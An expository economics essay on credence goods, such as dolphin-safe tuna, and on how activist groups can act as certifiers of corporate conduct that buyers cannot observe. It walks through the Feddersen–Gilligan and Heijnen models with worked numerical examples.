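# Activists as certifiers of corporate conduct that buyers cannot observe

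## Goods whose qualities buyers can never check

Some canned tuna comes from boats whose crews take care not to kill dolphins, and some doesn't. Many shoppers would pay more for the first kind, but they can't tell which kind they bought by looking at the tuna or eating it. Dolphin safety is what economists call a credence attribute, a quality that buyers cannot verify before or after they use the product. Other examples are how a factory treats its workers and how carefully an AI company tests a model for dangers before releasing it.

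Markets supply such qualities badly. A firm that spends money to spare dolphins can't prove that it did, and its competitors can make the same claim without spending anything. Someone outside the firm has to inform buyers, often an activist, meaning a group that cares about the firm's conduct itself and not about profit from the market. Environmental groups did this for tuna. *Certification Mechanisms for Credence Attributes of Foods* (Sheldon, 2016) traces the "dolphin-friendly" label to dealings between those groups, the tuna industry and the US government.

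### Search, experience and credence

The economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities from experience qualities in 1970, and restated the distinction with examples in *Advertising as Information* (1974). A buyer can judge a search quality, such as the style of a dress, by inspection before paying. She learns an experience quality, such as the taste of canned tuna, only after buying. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which buyers cannot evaluate in normal use. Their examples include an appendix operation. Whether the patient needed it depends on whether the organ was diseased, which he is in no position to know.

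One product can have all three kinds of attribute. For canned tuna, the size of the can is a search attribute, the taste is an experience attribute, and whether dolphins were harmed in the catch is a credence attribute.

"Never" is slightly too strong, because on Darby and Karni's definition a buyer could assess a credence quality by paying for extra information. A shopper could charter a boat and follow the fishing fleet. Nobody will do that for one can of fish, but one group could do it once and tell a million shoppers. This creates a role for a certifier, which here means any third party that tells buyers, by label, grade or exposure, whether a firm has a credence attribute.

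### Two literatures with one name

A search for "credence goods" mostly turns up papers about doctors, mechanics and taxi drivers. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017) describes two "more or less disjunct" bodies of work that share the term.

In expert services, the seller knows what the buyer needs and the buyer doesn't. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes how a mechanic may do too little, do too much, or bill for work he never did. Kerschbamer and Sutter report a field experiment in Athens in which undercover passengers took 348 taxi rides. Drivers overcharged passengers who spoke English in 23% of cases and those who spoke Greek in 6%.

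Buyers of dolphin-friendly tuna know what they want but can't check whether they got it. Rehsmann, Roussillon and Schweinzer (2025), in *Contesting fake news*, call such products "label credence goods" and remark that few papers study them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give organic food, dolphin-friendly tuna and low-emission electricity as typical examples. The research on activists as certifiers concerns goods of this kind.

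The distinction matters because remedies for one kind of good don't work for the other. A car owner can tell whether the car runs and can follow the advice that opens Dulleck and Kerschbamer's survey, which is to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. A tuna buyer has no comparable evidence to ask for.

Sheldon thinks economists who study food labels wrongly assume that shoppers already know which qualities are worth having, when somebody had to persuade them. Before activists certified tuna, they had to convince people that fishing was killing too many dolphins. Sheldon thinks they were right, but he also cites critics who say the expert committee behind the 2015 US dietary guidelines overlooked relevant evidence about saturated fat. His criticism of the economists seems fair, because a group that decides what to grade also tells buyers what to care about, and a model that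 takes buyers' wishes as given leaves out that part of its influence.

### Why nobody pays for the clean method

The clean technology gives a product the credence attribute, while the dirty technology is cheaper but does not. If clean production costs 2 more per can and every buyer would pay 5 more for a can she knew to be clean, switching to clean production creates 3 of value per can, which the firm and the buyer could split. Firms would switch if buyers could see the difference.

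Buyers can't see which cans are clean, so what a buyer will pay for any can depends on what share of the cans on the shelf she guesses are clean. If a clean can is worth 5.00 extra to her and she thinks half are clean, an average can is worth 2.50 extra.

| Share of cans buyers believe clean | Extra price they will pay | Left for a clean firm after its extra cost | Left for a dirty firm |
|---|---|---|---|
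| All | 5.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Half | 2.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| None | 0.00 | −2.00 | 0.00 |

In every row the dirty firm is ahead by 2. A firm can't move buyers to a higher row by going clean, because they don't notice the change. So each firm goes dirty, buyers who understand the business expect this, and the market settles in the bottom row, where 3 of value is lost on every can. Making buyers care more doesn't help, because the dirty firm would still be ahead by 2 even if they would pay 50 extra for a clean can.

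This is a case of moral hazard, a firm's temptation to skip a costly action because nobody can see whether it was taken. A related problem, adverse selection, arises when firms differ from the start and can't change their methods. If 30% of tuna boats are clean and will stay that way, buyers who know this figure will pay at most 1.50 extra for a can of unknown origin, which doesn't cover the clean boats' extra cost of 2. The clean boats leave the business, the share of clean cans falls to zero, and buyers stop paying a premium. With these numbers, clean boats survive only if they make up at least 40% of the fleet. Economists call a market that collapses this way a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on bad products driving out good ones.

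Sheldon's own model adds the cost of entering the market. Two firms enter when buyers can see quality, one selling a high-quality good and the other a low-quality one. If buyers can't see quality, only one firm enters, and it sells the low-quality good at a monopoly price, because two firms selling it would undercut each other until neither recovered its entry cost. A trustworthy label brings the high-quality firm back, and the competition also lowers prices.

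### Why repeat purchase doesn't fix it

Buyers who dislike the taste of a tuna can stop buying it. Nelson calls repeat purchase the major control that consumers have over experience qualities. If the numbers stay the same but the extra 2 pays for better taste, a firm that cheats collects the premium of 5 only once, because the customer won't pay it again. An honest firm keeps 3 on every can. After two cans the honest firm has made 6 and the cheat 5, so even one repeat purchase is enough to make honesty more profitable.

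Customers can't tell whether a firm's tuna fishing harms dolphins, so they return to the dishonest firm as often as to the honest one. Over ten cans, the dishonest firm makes 50 and the honest firm makes 30. Repeat purchases make the problem worse, because each one widens the gap by another 2.

Nelson's own conditions lead to the same conclusion. He argued that repeat purchase can make an advertised claim credible if buyers' belief in the claim doesn't raise the firm's profit on first sales, or if the firm can make the claim true at no cost. "This tuna is dolphin-safe" meets neither condition, because belief in it brings in 5 and making it true costs 2. He also thought that heavy advertising could signal a good product, partly because brands that customers will buy again gain most from being remembered. That signal also disappears when clean and dirty brands keep their customers equally well.

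Repeat purchases still matter for these goods. McCluskey, in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Organic Foods*, finds that high-quality credence goods require both repeat purchases and third-party monitoring. When an outsider can expose cheating, a seller that cheats risks losing its future sales.

### Who could tell the buyer

The firm knows the truth about its conduct but has reason to distort it. What it says about its own boats is cheap talk, a message it can send freely and buyers cannot check. *Game Theory Analysis of Third-Party Regulation in Organic Supply Chains* (Zambujal-Oliveira, Silva and Vasconcelos, 2025) starts from a similar incentive for farmers to sell conventional food as organic at the higher price. But firms sometimes want buyers to be informed. Rehsmann and colleagues model two firms that release information, which together determines how accurately a public ranking sorts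 them. If buyers differ only a little in how much they value quality, both firms make the ranking more accurate, even the worse one, because products that buyers can tell apart don't have to compete on price alone. If buyers differ a lot, the worse firm starts releasing misleading information to make the ranking less accurate.

The state can demand records and punish lies, which no private group can do. But the regulator often depends on the industry for information and may come to serve it. Sheldon worries about things like financial ties between members of US Food and Drug Administration advisory committees and the companies whose products they review.

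A paid certifier wants fees. A clean firm would pay up to 3 for a true label, which is the premium minus its extra cost, while a dirty firm would pay up to 5 for a false one. A certifier that cared only about this year's income would therefore sell to the dirty firm. The fear of being found out and losing buyers' trust restrains it, but buyers are badly placed to detect a false label.

Activists don't certify companies for the fee. Feddersen and Gilligan (2001) argued in *Saints and Markets* that an activist who supplies information can change what firms produce and make the market work better. But an activist who wants cleaner production than buyers would pay for has a motive to exaggerate. Activists also don't necessarily target the worst offender. Sheldon recalls that the campaign group Global Exchange threatened Starbucks with a boycott over fair-trade coffee in 2000, when the company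 already had a reputation for social responsibility.

### The vocabulary of the models

Economists study these situations as games, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing only his or her own. When some players know things that others don't, an equilibrium also involves beliefs. In *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, Hu and Lei (2023) apply this to a seller who advises a client. The client's beliefs must fit how the seller actually behaves, and each must be doing as well as possible given what the other does. In the table above, the bottom row is an equilibrium, but the top row isn't, because buyers would be trusting firms that all have a reason to cheat.

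A pooling equilibrium is a stable outcome in which all types act alike, so observers cannot tell them apart. If every tuna company prints a smiling dolphin on the can, the dolphin carries no information. *Deceptive Advertising with Rational Buyers* (Ursino, Piccolo and Tedeschi, 2012) studies equilibria of this kind, in which good and bad sellers post the same price and the bad ones deceive their customers.

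In a separating equilibrium, different types act differently, so others can tell them apart. Suppose a company could invite independent observers onto its boats. This would separate clean companies from dirty ones only if it cost a clean company less than 3, since otherwise the clean method would no longer pay, and a dirty company at least 5, since otherwise it would invite observers too. Talk alone doesn't separate them because it is free for both.

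A mixed strategy is a choice made at random with set probabilities, so that the other side cannot predict it. Inspection makes mixed strategies almost unavoidable. If the company were certain to be clean, an activist would stop paying for inspections, and the company would then go dirty. Mechanics and their customers can end up in the same position. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews a model in which the seller overcharges only some of the time, because customers sometimes refuse the expensive repair.

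In the tuna example, suppose the activist inspects half the time and publishes only when it finds dirty production, and the company is clean two times in three. Buyers can't see whether an inspection took place, so when they hear nothing they put the chance of clean production at 80% and pay 4 extra. A clean company keeps 2 of that. A dirty one keeps the full 4 if nobody inspects and gets nothing if somebody does, which also averages 2, so the company has no reason to prefer either method. One inspection in three finds dirty production, so the activist has no reason to prefer inspecting or not inspecting if exposing a dirty company is worth three times the cost of an inspection to it.

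That outcome is much better than the bottom row of the table, but buyers must believe the activist, and the firm must then invest. If buyers suspect that the activist would denounce the company whatever it found, an exposé won't reduce the premium, and going dirty is profitable again. Even if buyers trust the activist completely, it may be able to afford to inspect only one time in five. A dirty company then risks losing at most 1 on average to save 2, so it will stay dirty.

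## The Feddersen–Gilligan model of an activist who informs buyers

In the 1980s the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, showed the public images of dolphins that had died because of the way StarKist caught its tuna. Buyers had no way of finding this out for themselves. StarKist wasn't breaking the law, and its parent company, Heinz, had never explicitly claimed that the tuna was dolphin-safe. Volden and Wiseman (2015) recount the episode in *Government Standards, Activists, and the Prospects for Self-Regulation* and say the campaign had real consequences in the market.

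Feddersen and Gilligan's model has an activist group whose only power is to inform buyers. In it, firms can end up differing in how cleanly they produce, even though no buyer observes the difference.

### Who moves when, and what they know

Later papers describe how the model is built. According to van der Made (2019), in *Strategic Activism in an Uncertain World*, it has two firms, and both are price-takers, meaning that they must accept the market price and cannot set their own. Their products are imperfect substitutes, so a buyer who prefers one brand might switch to the other but needs a reason. Each firm can use a damaging technology or a more expensive clean one. The game runs in this order:

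1. Each firm chooses the clean or the dirty technology, and buyers don't see the choice.
2. The activist may investigate one of the two firms, at no cost, and learns which technology it uses.
3. The activist tells all buyers whether that firm is clean or dirty.
4. Buyers decide which firm to buy from.

Each firm knows its own technology but not whether the activist will investigate it. The activist learns one firm's technology and has to guess the other's. Buyers know only what the activist tells them and what they can work out about everyone's motives. The model assumes that everyone knows what clean production costs and how much the activist cares about the issue. Van der Made's model drops this simplification.

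Because the price is fixed, a firm's profit depends only on its cost per can and the number of cans it sells. Clean production raises the cost, so it pays only if it brings in or keeps enough customers. A buyer weighs how much she likes each brand against how likely each is to be clean. The activist wants to reduce the amount of dirty production, no matter who buys the cans.

Buyers and activists therefore care about slightly different things. Van der Made makes this explicit in his own model, where the activist's loss grows with every dirty unit sold, while a consumer minds only buying from a damaging firm herself. A shopper who can't save the dolphins alone may still not want to eat tuna caught in a way that killed them. This difference gives the activist a motive to exaggerate.

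Without an activist, both firms would be dirty, for the reasons given in the tuna example. Volden and Wiseman reach the same result in their own model, even if the government announces a high standard that it can't enforce. The announcement makes consumers value quality more, but a firm whose quality they can't see still produces only the low-quality good.

### How the threat of a report works

Van der Made argues that activists can use information in the short run to steer buyers away from a damaging product, and in the long run to get firms to change their technology by threatening to expose them. His examples include the office-supplies firm Staples, which agreed to stop using wood from endangered forests after the Rainforest Action Network revealed that its paper came from old-growth trees.

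The second effect depends on a simple comparison. The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from Feddersen and Gilligan.

Suppose a tuna company has 100 buyers, who each buy one can. The company makes a profit of 10 per can if it fishes the dirty way and 8 if it fishes cleanly, because clean fishing costs 2 more per can. If it fishes the dirty way, the activist reports this with probability *a*, and half of the buyers then leave.

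A clean company earns 8 × 100 = 800. A dirty company earns 1,000 if nobody reports it and 500 if somebody does, which averages 1,000(1 − 0.5*a*). The company does at least as well by going clean when

800 ≥ 1,000(1 − 0.5*a*), or *a* ≥ 0.4.

A dirty company will go clean if it faces at least a 40% chance of a report, so the activist doesn't have to catch it every time. If only a quarter of its buyers would leave, the dirty company earns 1,000(1 − 0.25*a*), and the chance of a report, *a*, has to be at least 80%.

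The threshold is the saving from dirty production divided by the loss from exposure. In the first case the company saves 200 by being dirty and loses 500 if the activist reports it, so the threshold is 200/500, or 0.4. A company with larger profit margins is easier to deter, because each lost customer costs it more. If the margin were 20, exposure would cost 1,000 and a 20% chance of a report would be enough. If the margin were still 10 but clean fishing cost 5 more per can, the company would go clean only if a report were certain, and at any higher extra cost no activist could deter it.

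How much buyers care now matters, unlike in a market without information. Each additional buyer who would refuse to buy from a dirty firm lowers the threshold.

Calveras and Ganuza (2014), in *Building a reputation as a socially responsible firm*, prove both points in a related model. One firm in a competitive market can pay a fixed cost to become clean and then charge a premium. Buyers get a single signal about the firm, which combines information from the media, activist groups and the firm itself. A clean firm always gets a good signal, while a dirty firm gets a bad one with a set probability and otherwise gets a good one. That probability measures how accurate the information is. The firm has a stronger incentive to become clean when the information is more accurate and when buyers have stronger consciences.

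Suppose in their model that a good signal lets the firm earn 500 and clean technology costs 200. A clean firm keeps 300, while a dirty one earns 500 if it escapes detection and nothing if it doesn't. Clean production is worthwhile if the chance of detection is at least 0.4, the same as for the tuna company. But in their model, more accurate information also raises the amount a firm earns from a good signal, because fewer dirty firms could have received one.

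Calveras and Ganuza also note that a firm can try to change the chance of detection, for instance by lobbying the media. If the firm can obscure the information, it will, and the outcome in which it behaves cleanly may disappear. This can leave the firm worse off, because buyers stop paying for a quality they no longer believe in. They suggest that this is one reason companies form partnerships with outside groups, as the fruit company Chiquita did with the Rainforest Alliance. By letting in an outsider with its own reputation, the company gives up its ability to mislead people.

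### Two firms and one investigation

Feddersen and Gilligan's activist can investigate only one of two firms. According to van der Made, the activist's threat can induce one or both firms to adopt the clean technology. The tuna illustration can show when each outcome is possible.

Suppose two companies, A and B, have 100 buyers each. Some are ethical buyers, who will switch brands to avoid dirty tuna. The rest don't care about dolphins or like their own brand too much to leave it. The companies choose their technologies at the same time, the activist reports truthfully, and buyers believe the report. The activist can investigate only one company, so the two companies' chances of being investigated can't add up to more than 1.

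Suppose everyone expects both companies to be clean, and half of each company's buyers are ethical. Each company stays clean if it faces at least a 40% chance of investigation. The activist can achieve this by flipping a coin to decide which company to investigate, which gives each a 50% chance. If only a quarter of the buyers are ethical, each company needs to face an 80% chance. The activist can't give both companies that chance with only one investigation, so they can't both be certain to stay clean.

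The activist might then concentrate on A. Suppose 30 of each company's 100 buyers are ethical, and everyone expects A to be clean and B to be dirty. B's 30 ethical buyers move to A, which now sells 130 cans at a profit of 8 each, or 1,040. If A secretly went dirty, it would save 2 on each can, or 260. But if the activist reported it, the 30 newcomers would have no reason to stay, and A would lose a profit of 10 on each of them, or 300. A stays clean if the chance of investigation is at least 260/300, or about 0.87. B rarely faces an investigation, so it has little to gain from going clean, and it sells its remaining 70 cans for a profit of 700.

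| Ethical buyers per 100 | Chance of investigation A must face if B is clean | Chance A must face if B is dirty | Firms that can be certain to be clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | Not even certainty is enough | None |
| 25 | 0.80 | 1.00 | One |
| 30 | 0.67 | 0.87 | One |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | One or both |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | One or both |

The chance has to be higher when B is dirty because A has more customers then, so it would save more money by cheating.

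The market moves down this table as the two products become closer substitutes. People who care about dolphins but love the taste of A's tuna will stay with A whatever they hear. If B's tuna tastes nearly the same, more buyers who care about dolphins will leave A after a bad report. A report hurts a firm only if buyers have an acceptable alternative, so an activist has little power over either firm when their products are very different.

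The outcome in which only A is clean illustrates one of Feddersen and Gilligan's main results, that an activist can support equilibria in which firms differ on a credence attribute even though consumers never observe it. Buyers can infer which firm is clean from the firms' incentives. They know that the activist watches A closely and that A would lose money by cheating, so they correctly conclude that A is clean. They also know that nobody watches B, so they correctly conclude that B is dirty.

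The activist in this outcome spends nearly all its effort on the firm that behaves well. In the illustration, A is clean because the activist watches it, and A would go dirty if the activist watched B instead. This could explain why campaigners sometimes target a company that is already better than its rivals, a choice that people complain about. Starbucks, which had a good reputation, was one such target. But this doesn't prove that campaigners choose their targets for this reason, since a famous company also attracts more press.

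Being watched benefits A, which earns 1,040 as the only clean company, compared with 1,000 when both are dirty. B's profit falls from 1,000 to 700. So a company might want an activist to watch it, as long as the activist doesn't watch its competitor. If half of the buyers are ethical, A earns 1,200 and B earns 500. If the activist watches both companies closely enough to keep them clean, each earns 800, and both would prefer to have no activist.

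### When firms choose at random

Van der Made reports that the model also has mixed-strategy equilibria. In some of these, both firms are likely to be clean if their products are close substitutes. An activist can therefore influence both firms even when it can't guarantee that either is clean.

In the table's row with 25 ethical buyers per 100, one investigation can't guarantee that both companies stay clean. In this example, an ethical buyer switches brands if the other brand is at least 10 percentage points more likely to be clean. The activist investigates A half the time and B the other half, and each company is dirty one time in ten.

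If the activist reports that A is clean, buyers know that A is clean and put B's chance at 90%. The gap is exactly 10 points, so B's ethical buyers don't mind whether they switch or stay. Suppose about 16 of the 25 switch. If the activist reports that A is dirty, all 25 of A's ethical buyers leave for B. A company's profits are then as follows:

| | If the activist investigates it | If the activist investigates its rival | Average |
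|---|---|---|---|
| Clean company | 928 | 705 | About 816 |
| Dirty company | 750 | 881 | About 816 |

A clean company gains 16 customers when the activist investigates it, and a dirty one loses 25. When the activist investigates the rival instead, the company loses 16 customers nine times in ten, because the rival is clean, and gains 25 the other time, because the rival is dirty. Its sales then average about 88 cans. A dirty company earns 10 per can and a clean one earns 8. Averaged over both cases, the two technologies bring in the same profit, so a company has no reason to prefer either.

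If companies were dirty more than one time in ten, every ethical buyer would leave the uninvestigated brand when the other one got a good report. Companies would then gain so much from a good report that they would prefer to be clean. If companies were dirty less often than that, no ethical buyer would switch after a good report, and companies would be tempted to be dirty. The rate of dirty production in this equilibrium is therefore the rate at which ethical buyers are indifferent between switching and staying.

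Ethical buyers switch brands more readily when the brands are close substitutes. If the two brands taste nearly alike, a 10-point difference is enough to make an ethical buyer switch, and each company is clean 90% of the time. If the tastes differ more, it takes a 30-point difference, and each company is clean only 70% of the time. The chance that both are clean falls from 81% to 49%.

In the equilibrium where both companies choose at random, one investigation in ten finds something, and the public sees an occasional scandal. In the equilibrium where both are certain to be clean, the activist investigates but never finds anything. Someone who counted scandals would conclude that this second activist had achieved nothing, even though it would be the only reason either company was clean.

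Volden and Wiseman's examples include a scandal and a possible case of deterrence. In 1991 the British branch of the World Wildlife Fund checked timber companies' claims about their environmental practices and found that several were misleading or false. In January 2015 the restaurant chain Chipotle took pork off the menu at about 600 of its restaurants, presumably because some suppliers had broken its rules on how to treat pigs. No activist had exposed the problem. Volden and Wiseman suggest that activists may have been a latent threat. They are right to qualify this with "perhaps", because a company that sells itself on humanely raised meat may have other reasons for keeping its word, and we cannot observe what it would have done without the threat.

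### Which outcome to expect

Both companies can also stay dirty even with an activist if buyers ignore its reports, which is always a possible outcome because the reports are cheap talk.

Buyers also have to decide whether to trust the activist, which is a serious problem when the activist is biased toward environmental protection. Mahenc and Volle (2019), in *Watching the Watchers*, read Feddersen and Gilligan's paper mainly as a warning that such a certifier may send misleading messages.

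When half of the buyers are ethical, then, the same two companies could both be clean, both be dirty, or split with either one as the clean company. The outcome depends on what people expect from each other, and especially on whether buyers expect the activist to be worth listening to, because costs and tastes don't settle it. This limits what the model can predict. Feddersen and Gilligan claim that an activist can change the market, but predicting whether a particular activist will change a particular market requires evidence from outside the model.

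### Why welfare can rise, and when it doesn't

Feddersen and Gilligan find that the activist can increase the social welfare of market exchange by recovering some of the value lost when buyers can't tell clean production from dirty.

Suppose that each ethical buyer in the illustration values a clean can at 5 more than a dirty one, and nobody else cares. If half of the buyers are ethical and both companies go clean, 100 ethical buyers gain 5 each, for a total of 500. Clean production adds 2 to the cost of each of the 200 cans, for a total of 400. The market therefore gains 100 overall. The companies don't share in this gain because the price is fixed, so they can't charge buyers for the improvement.

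The market gains more if only A goes clean, because fewer clean cans go to people who don't care about them. All 100 ethical buyers still get clean tuna, but A makes only 150 clean cans, at an extra cost of 300. Fifty of those buyers give up a brand they slightly preferred. They were willing to switch for a 10-point improvement in the chance of getting something worth 5, so they lose at most 0.50 each, or 25 altogether. The total gain is at least 175.

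The gain isn't guaranteed. If a quarter of the buyers are ethical and only A goes clean, the 50 ethical buyers gain 250 in total. But A's 125 clean cans cost an extra 250 to make, which cancels the gain. The 25 buyers who switched brands also get tuna they like a little less, so the market as a whole is slightly worse off than it would be without the activist. In van der Made's own model, where campaigns cost money and firms set prices, total welfare often falls.

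These sums include only the value of tuna to its buyers and its cost to the companies that sell it. Someone who thinks a dolphin's life matters apart from what shoppers would pay to save it should add something for each clean can, which could easily reverse the ranking. With 50 ethical buyers per company, the total is 75 lower when both companies are clean than when only A is, but there are 50 more clean cans. If this added value is more than 1.50 per can, it is better for both companies to be clean.

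An activist would probably see it this way, which explains why an activist and an economist could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a campaign went well. The economist might be content with a market in which people who care can find clean tuna, while the activist would want the other company to change too.

### The assumptions that give the activist its power

Van der Made says that Feddersen and Gilligan's activist "wields considerable power" because it has no costs and firms can't set prices. He adds that its message reaches all consumers. Each of these assumptions makes the activist's threat stronger.

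The assumption that investigation is free matters most when the activist succeeds completely. An activist that had to pay for inspections would stop inspecting companies that were certain to be clean. It would also stop inspecting A when only A is clean, since everybody already knows what it would find. These outcomes hold only because the activist loses nothing by confirming what it already believes. Volden and Wiseman note that much of the literature on activists treats their engagement as costless, directly harmful to firms, or both. They assume neither in their own model.

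When prices are fixed, an exposed company can't cut its price to keep its customers. Suppose half of the company's 100 buyers are ethical. They value clean tuna at 5 more but would lose 0.50 worth of enjoyment by changing brands. If the company keeps its price, it loses these 50 customers and earns 500. If it could cut the price by 4.50, all 100 would stay, and it would earn 5.50 on each, or 550. Exposure would then cost it 450 instead of 500, and the minimum chance of a report that would keep it clean would rise from 0.40 to about 0.44. The less alike the two brands are, the smaller the price cut it needs. If these buyers would lose 1.50 worth of enjoyment by changing brands, the company could keep them all by cutting the price by 3.50, and the chance of a report would have to be at least 0.57.

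The threshold depends on how many buyers hear the report. It is 40% if every buyer hears it and half of them leave. If only 60% hear it, 30 buyers leave instead of 50, and the company stays clean only if the chance of a report is at least 67%. If only 40% hear it, 20 buyers leave, and the company stays clean only if it is certain that a report is coming.

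## When buyers should believe an activist

All of these thresholds depend on buyers believing the report, but buyers have a reason to doubt it. An activist that wants to reduce sales of dirty tuna gains whenever buyers think a company is dirty, so it would like to accuse the company whether or not the accusation is true.

The University of Groningen's *PhD research* (2007), a news item about a thesis by the economist Pim Heijnen, distinguishes two kinds of campaign. A campaign against fur only has to stress the cruelty, because everybody knows that fur comes from dead animals. A group that reveals something new must first convince people that it isn't twisting the facts. Real campaigns often combine the two, and buyers need to trust the activist's facts only for the part that informs them. *Entry Facilitation by Environmental Groups*, which discusses a Greenpeace campaign against toxic substances,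 acknowledges that the same advertisement might inform one consumer and persuade another.

### How much talk alone can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, model a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on what the sender tells her. In the model, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and the receiver can learn more when their interests are closer.

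Suppose a tuna company's damage is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 10. The activist knows the value and wants buyers to believe it is 1 point higher. Buyers want the truth. If they believed exact figures, an activist who found damage of 5 would say 6. Buyers would learn to subtract 1, the activist would then say 7, and soon buyers could learn nothing from exact figures.

Buyers can still believe an activist that uses only two rough grades. Suppose "low" means damage below 3 and "high" means damage above 3. Buyers who hear "low" estimate 1.5, and buyers who hear "high" estimate 6.5. An activist that finds damage of 2 would like buyers to believe 3. The honest grade leaves their estimate 1.5 points too low for the activist, and the false one would make it 3.5 points too high, so the activist tells the truth. The line between the grades has to be at 3 because an activist that finds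 damage of exactly 3 would like buyers to believe 4, which is 2.5 away from both estimates.

If the activist wanted to exaggerate by only half a point, it could credibly use three grades. If it wanted to exaggerate by 2.5 points or more, no grades would be credible, and buyers would do best to ignore it.

Many activists, though, want buyers to think as badly of the company as possible, not just somewhat worse than it deserves. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an employer who asks job applicants how good they are. They all say they are good, so the employer learns nothing. Buyers likewise learn nothing from an activist who would accuse the company whatever it did.

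### Whether fixed prices make the activist honest

In Feddersen and Gilligan's model, the activist's reports are cheap talk, yet buyers can learn from them. Heijnen objected in 2013 that this works only because the firms are price-takers. Activists and buyers both prefer less damage, but buyers also want low prices and activists don't. When prices can't change, this disagreement disappears, and their interests are close enough for buyers to learn from the reports.

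The objection is right about prices, but I think it overlooks how much competition discourages the activist from lying. Suppose the two tuna companies, A and B, have 50 ethical buyers each, and the activist finds that A is clean but calls it dirty. A's ethical buyers then move to B, which adds 50 dirty cans if B is dirty and none if B is clean. An activist who wants fewer dirty cans therefore can't gain from the lie.

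This argument holds only if buyers switch brands rather than give up tuna. Mahenc (2015), in *Honest versus Misleading Certification*, reads Feddersen and Gilligan as showing that an activist may call a clean good dirty to shrink total sales. Suppose that even a clean can does damage of 1, a dirty can does damage of 4, and half of the 50 buyers who leave A stop eating tuna. If the activist falsely calls A dirty, A sells 50 fewer clean cans and B sells 25 more cans. Total damage then falls by 25 if B is clean but rises by 50 if B is dirty. The activist will therefore lie if it thinks the chance that B is clean is more than two in three.

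*Information Provision by Interest Groups* (Van der Made, 2014) also models competing firms. In the model, an interest group reduces pollution by showing buyers which firms are dirtier, which shifts sales toward the cleaner ones. A group that reduces pollution this way has good reason to compare the firms accurately.

Some of the conflict returns when companies can change their prices. If buyers think one company is cleaner than the other, both can charge more, and some people will buy less tuna. An activist who wants people to eat less tuna might therefore invent a difference between two companies that behave the same way. So buyers can give some weight to an activist's unsupported claim when it compares rivals and most shoppers will buy from one of them anyway. If the company has no rival, or the activist also dislikes the clean product, buyers need more than the activist's word.

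### Spending as evidence

Heijnen's own model has a single company and an activist who knows how much damage its product does. The activist can't prove anything, but it can run an expensive campaign, and buyers can see roughly what the campaign cost. A prime-time television advertisement is obviously expensive, for example. The company's technology is fixed in this version, and clean and dirty production cost the same. (In another version the company chooses.)

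The order of play is simple:

1. Chance decides whether damage per can is low or high. The company and the activist learn which, and buyers don't.
2. The activist decides how much to spend on a campaign, and the company sets its price.
3. Buyers see the spending and the price, form a belief about the damage, and decide whether to buy.

Suppose there are a million shoppers. A can is worth 3 to each of them before they think about damage, and it costs 1 to make. Damage is either 2 or 4. Shoppers differ in how much they mind it, and Heijnen gives each a number θ, spread evenly from 0 to 1. A shopper's gain from a can is then

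*V* − *p* − θμ,

where *V* is the can's value to her, *p* is its price and μ is the damage she expects. She buys if this isn't negative, so the share of shoppers who buy is (*V* − *p*)/μ.

The company earns *p* − 1 on each can. Its total profit is (3 − *p*)(*p* − 1)/μ, which is highest at a price of 2, whatever damage buyers expect. A clean company can't prove it is clean by charging an unusual price, because a dirty company would gain just as much from charging it. Both charge 2, which Heijnen writes as *p**, so *V* − *p** is 1. Half of the shoppers buy if they expect damage of 2, and a quarter buy if they expect 4.

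The activist minds every can sold. Suppose it counts a low-damage can as a loss of 4 and a high-damage can as a loss of 12. Buyers take a big campaign to mean high damage and anything less to mean low damage. The activist's position, in millions, is then as follows:

| True damage | Activist's loss if it stays silent | Its loss if it campaigns | Most it would pay for a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
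| 2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.25 × 4 = 1, plus the cost | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 × 12 = 6 | 0.25 × 12 = 3, plus the cost | 3 |

A campaign that costs between 1 and 3 million is worth paying for only when damage is high. If it cost 0.80, the activist would run it against a clean product too, and buyers would learn nothing. If it cost 3.50, the activist would never run it. The general formula for the most that an activist would pay is

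(*V* − *p**)(1/*d*<sub>L</sub> − 1/*d*<sub>H</sub>)*g*,

where *d*<sub>L</sub> and *d*<sub>H</sub> are the low and high damage and *g* is the activist's loss per can. The bracket with the damages is 1/2 − 1/4, or 0.25. Setting *g* to 4 gives Heijnen's lower bound of 1, and setting it to 12 gives his upper bound of 3.

In this separating equilibrium, nobody gains by acting differently, and buyers' beliefs are correct. When damage is low, the activist spends nothing, because silence already leaves buyers with the most favourable belief they could hold, and spending less than the full cost of a campaign wouldn't change it. When damage is high, spending less than a full campaign costs would leave buyers thinking the tuna is clean, and spending more would achieve nothing. The company can't do better than a price of 2, because buyers would suspect the worst at any other price. In the cheapest version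 of this equilibrium, a campaign costs exactly 1, so an activist facing a clean product is indifferent between campaigning and staying silent, and stays silent.

The wording of the advertisement doesn't matter in this model. A campaign that cost 1.50 and showed only a picture of a boat would be as convincing as a detailed report, because buyers know that nobody would spend that much to attack clean tuna.

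Buyers and the company both benefit on average when the activist can campaign, but the activist may not. Suppose that low and high damage are equally likely. Without a campaign, buyers expect damage of 3 and a third of them buy. If the activist can campaign, the company sells half a million cans when damage is low and a quarter of a million when it is high. Its average sales rise to 0.375 million, and buyers make better choices. The activist's average loss from the cans falls from 2.67 to 2.50, but it also spends an average of 0.50 on the campaign. Its total loss is therefore 3.00, which is more than it would lose if nobody could advertise.

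With these numbers, the activist is worse off unless low damage is certain. Heijnen proves that an activist gains only if it minds high damage much more than buyers do and damage is probably low. If it counted a high-damage can as a loss of 20 instead of 12, it would gain whenever the chance of low damage was above one half. So people who could usefully inform buyers will often not want to do so unless they care much more about damage than buyers do, and buyers have the most reason to distrust such people.

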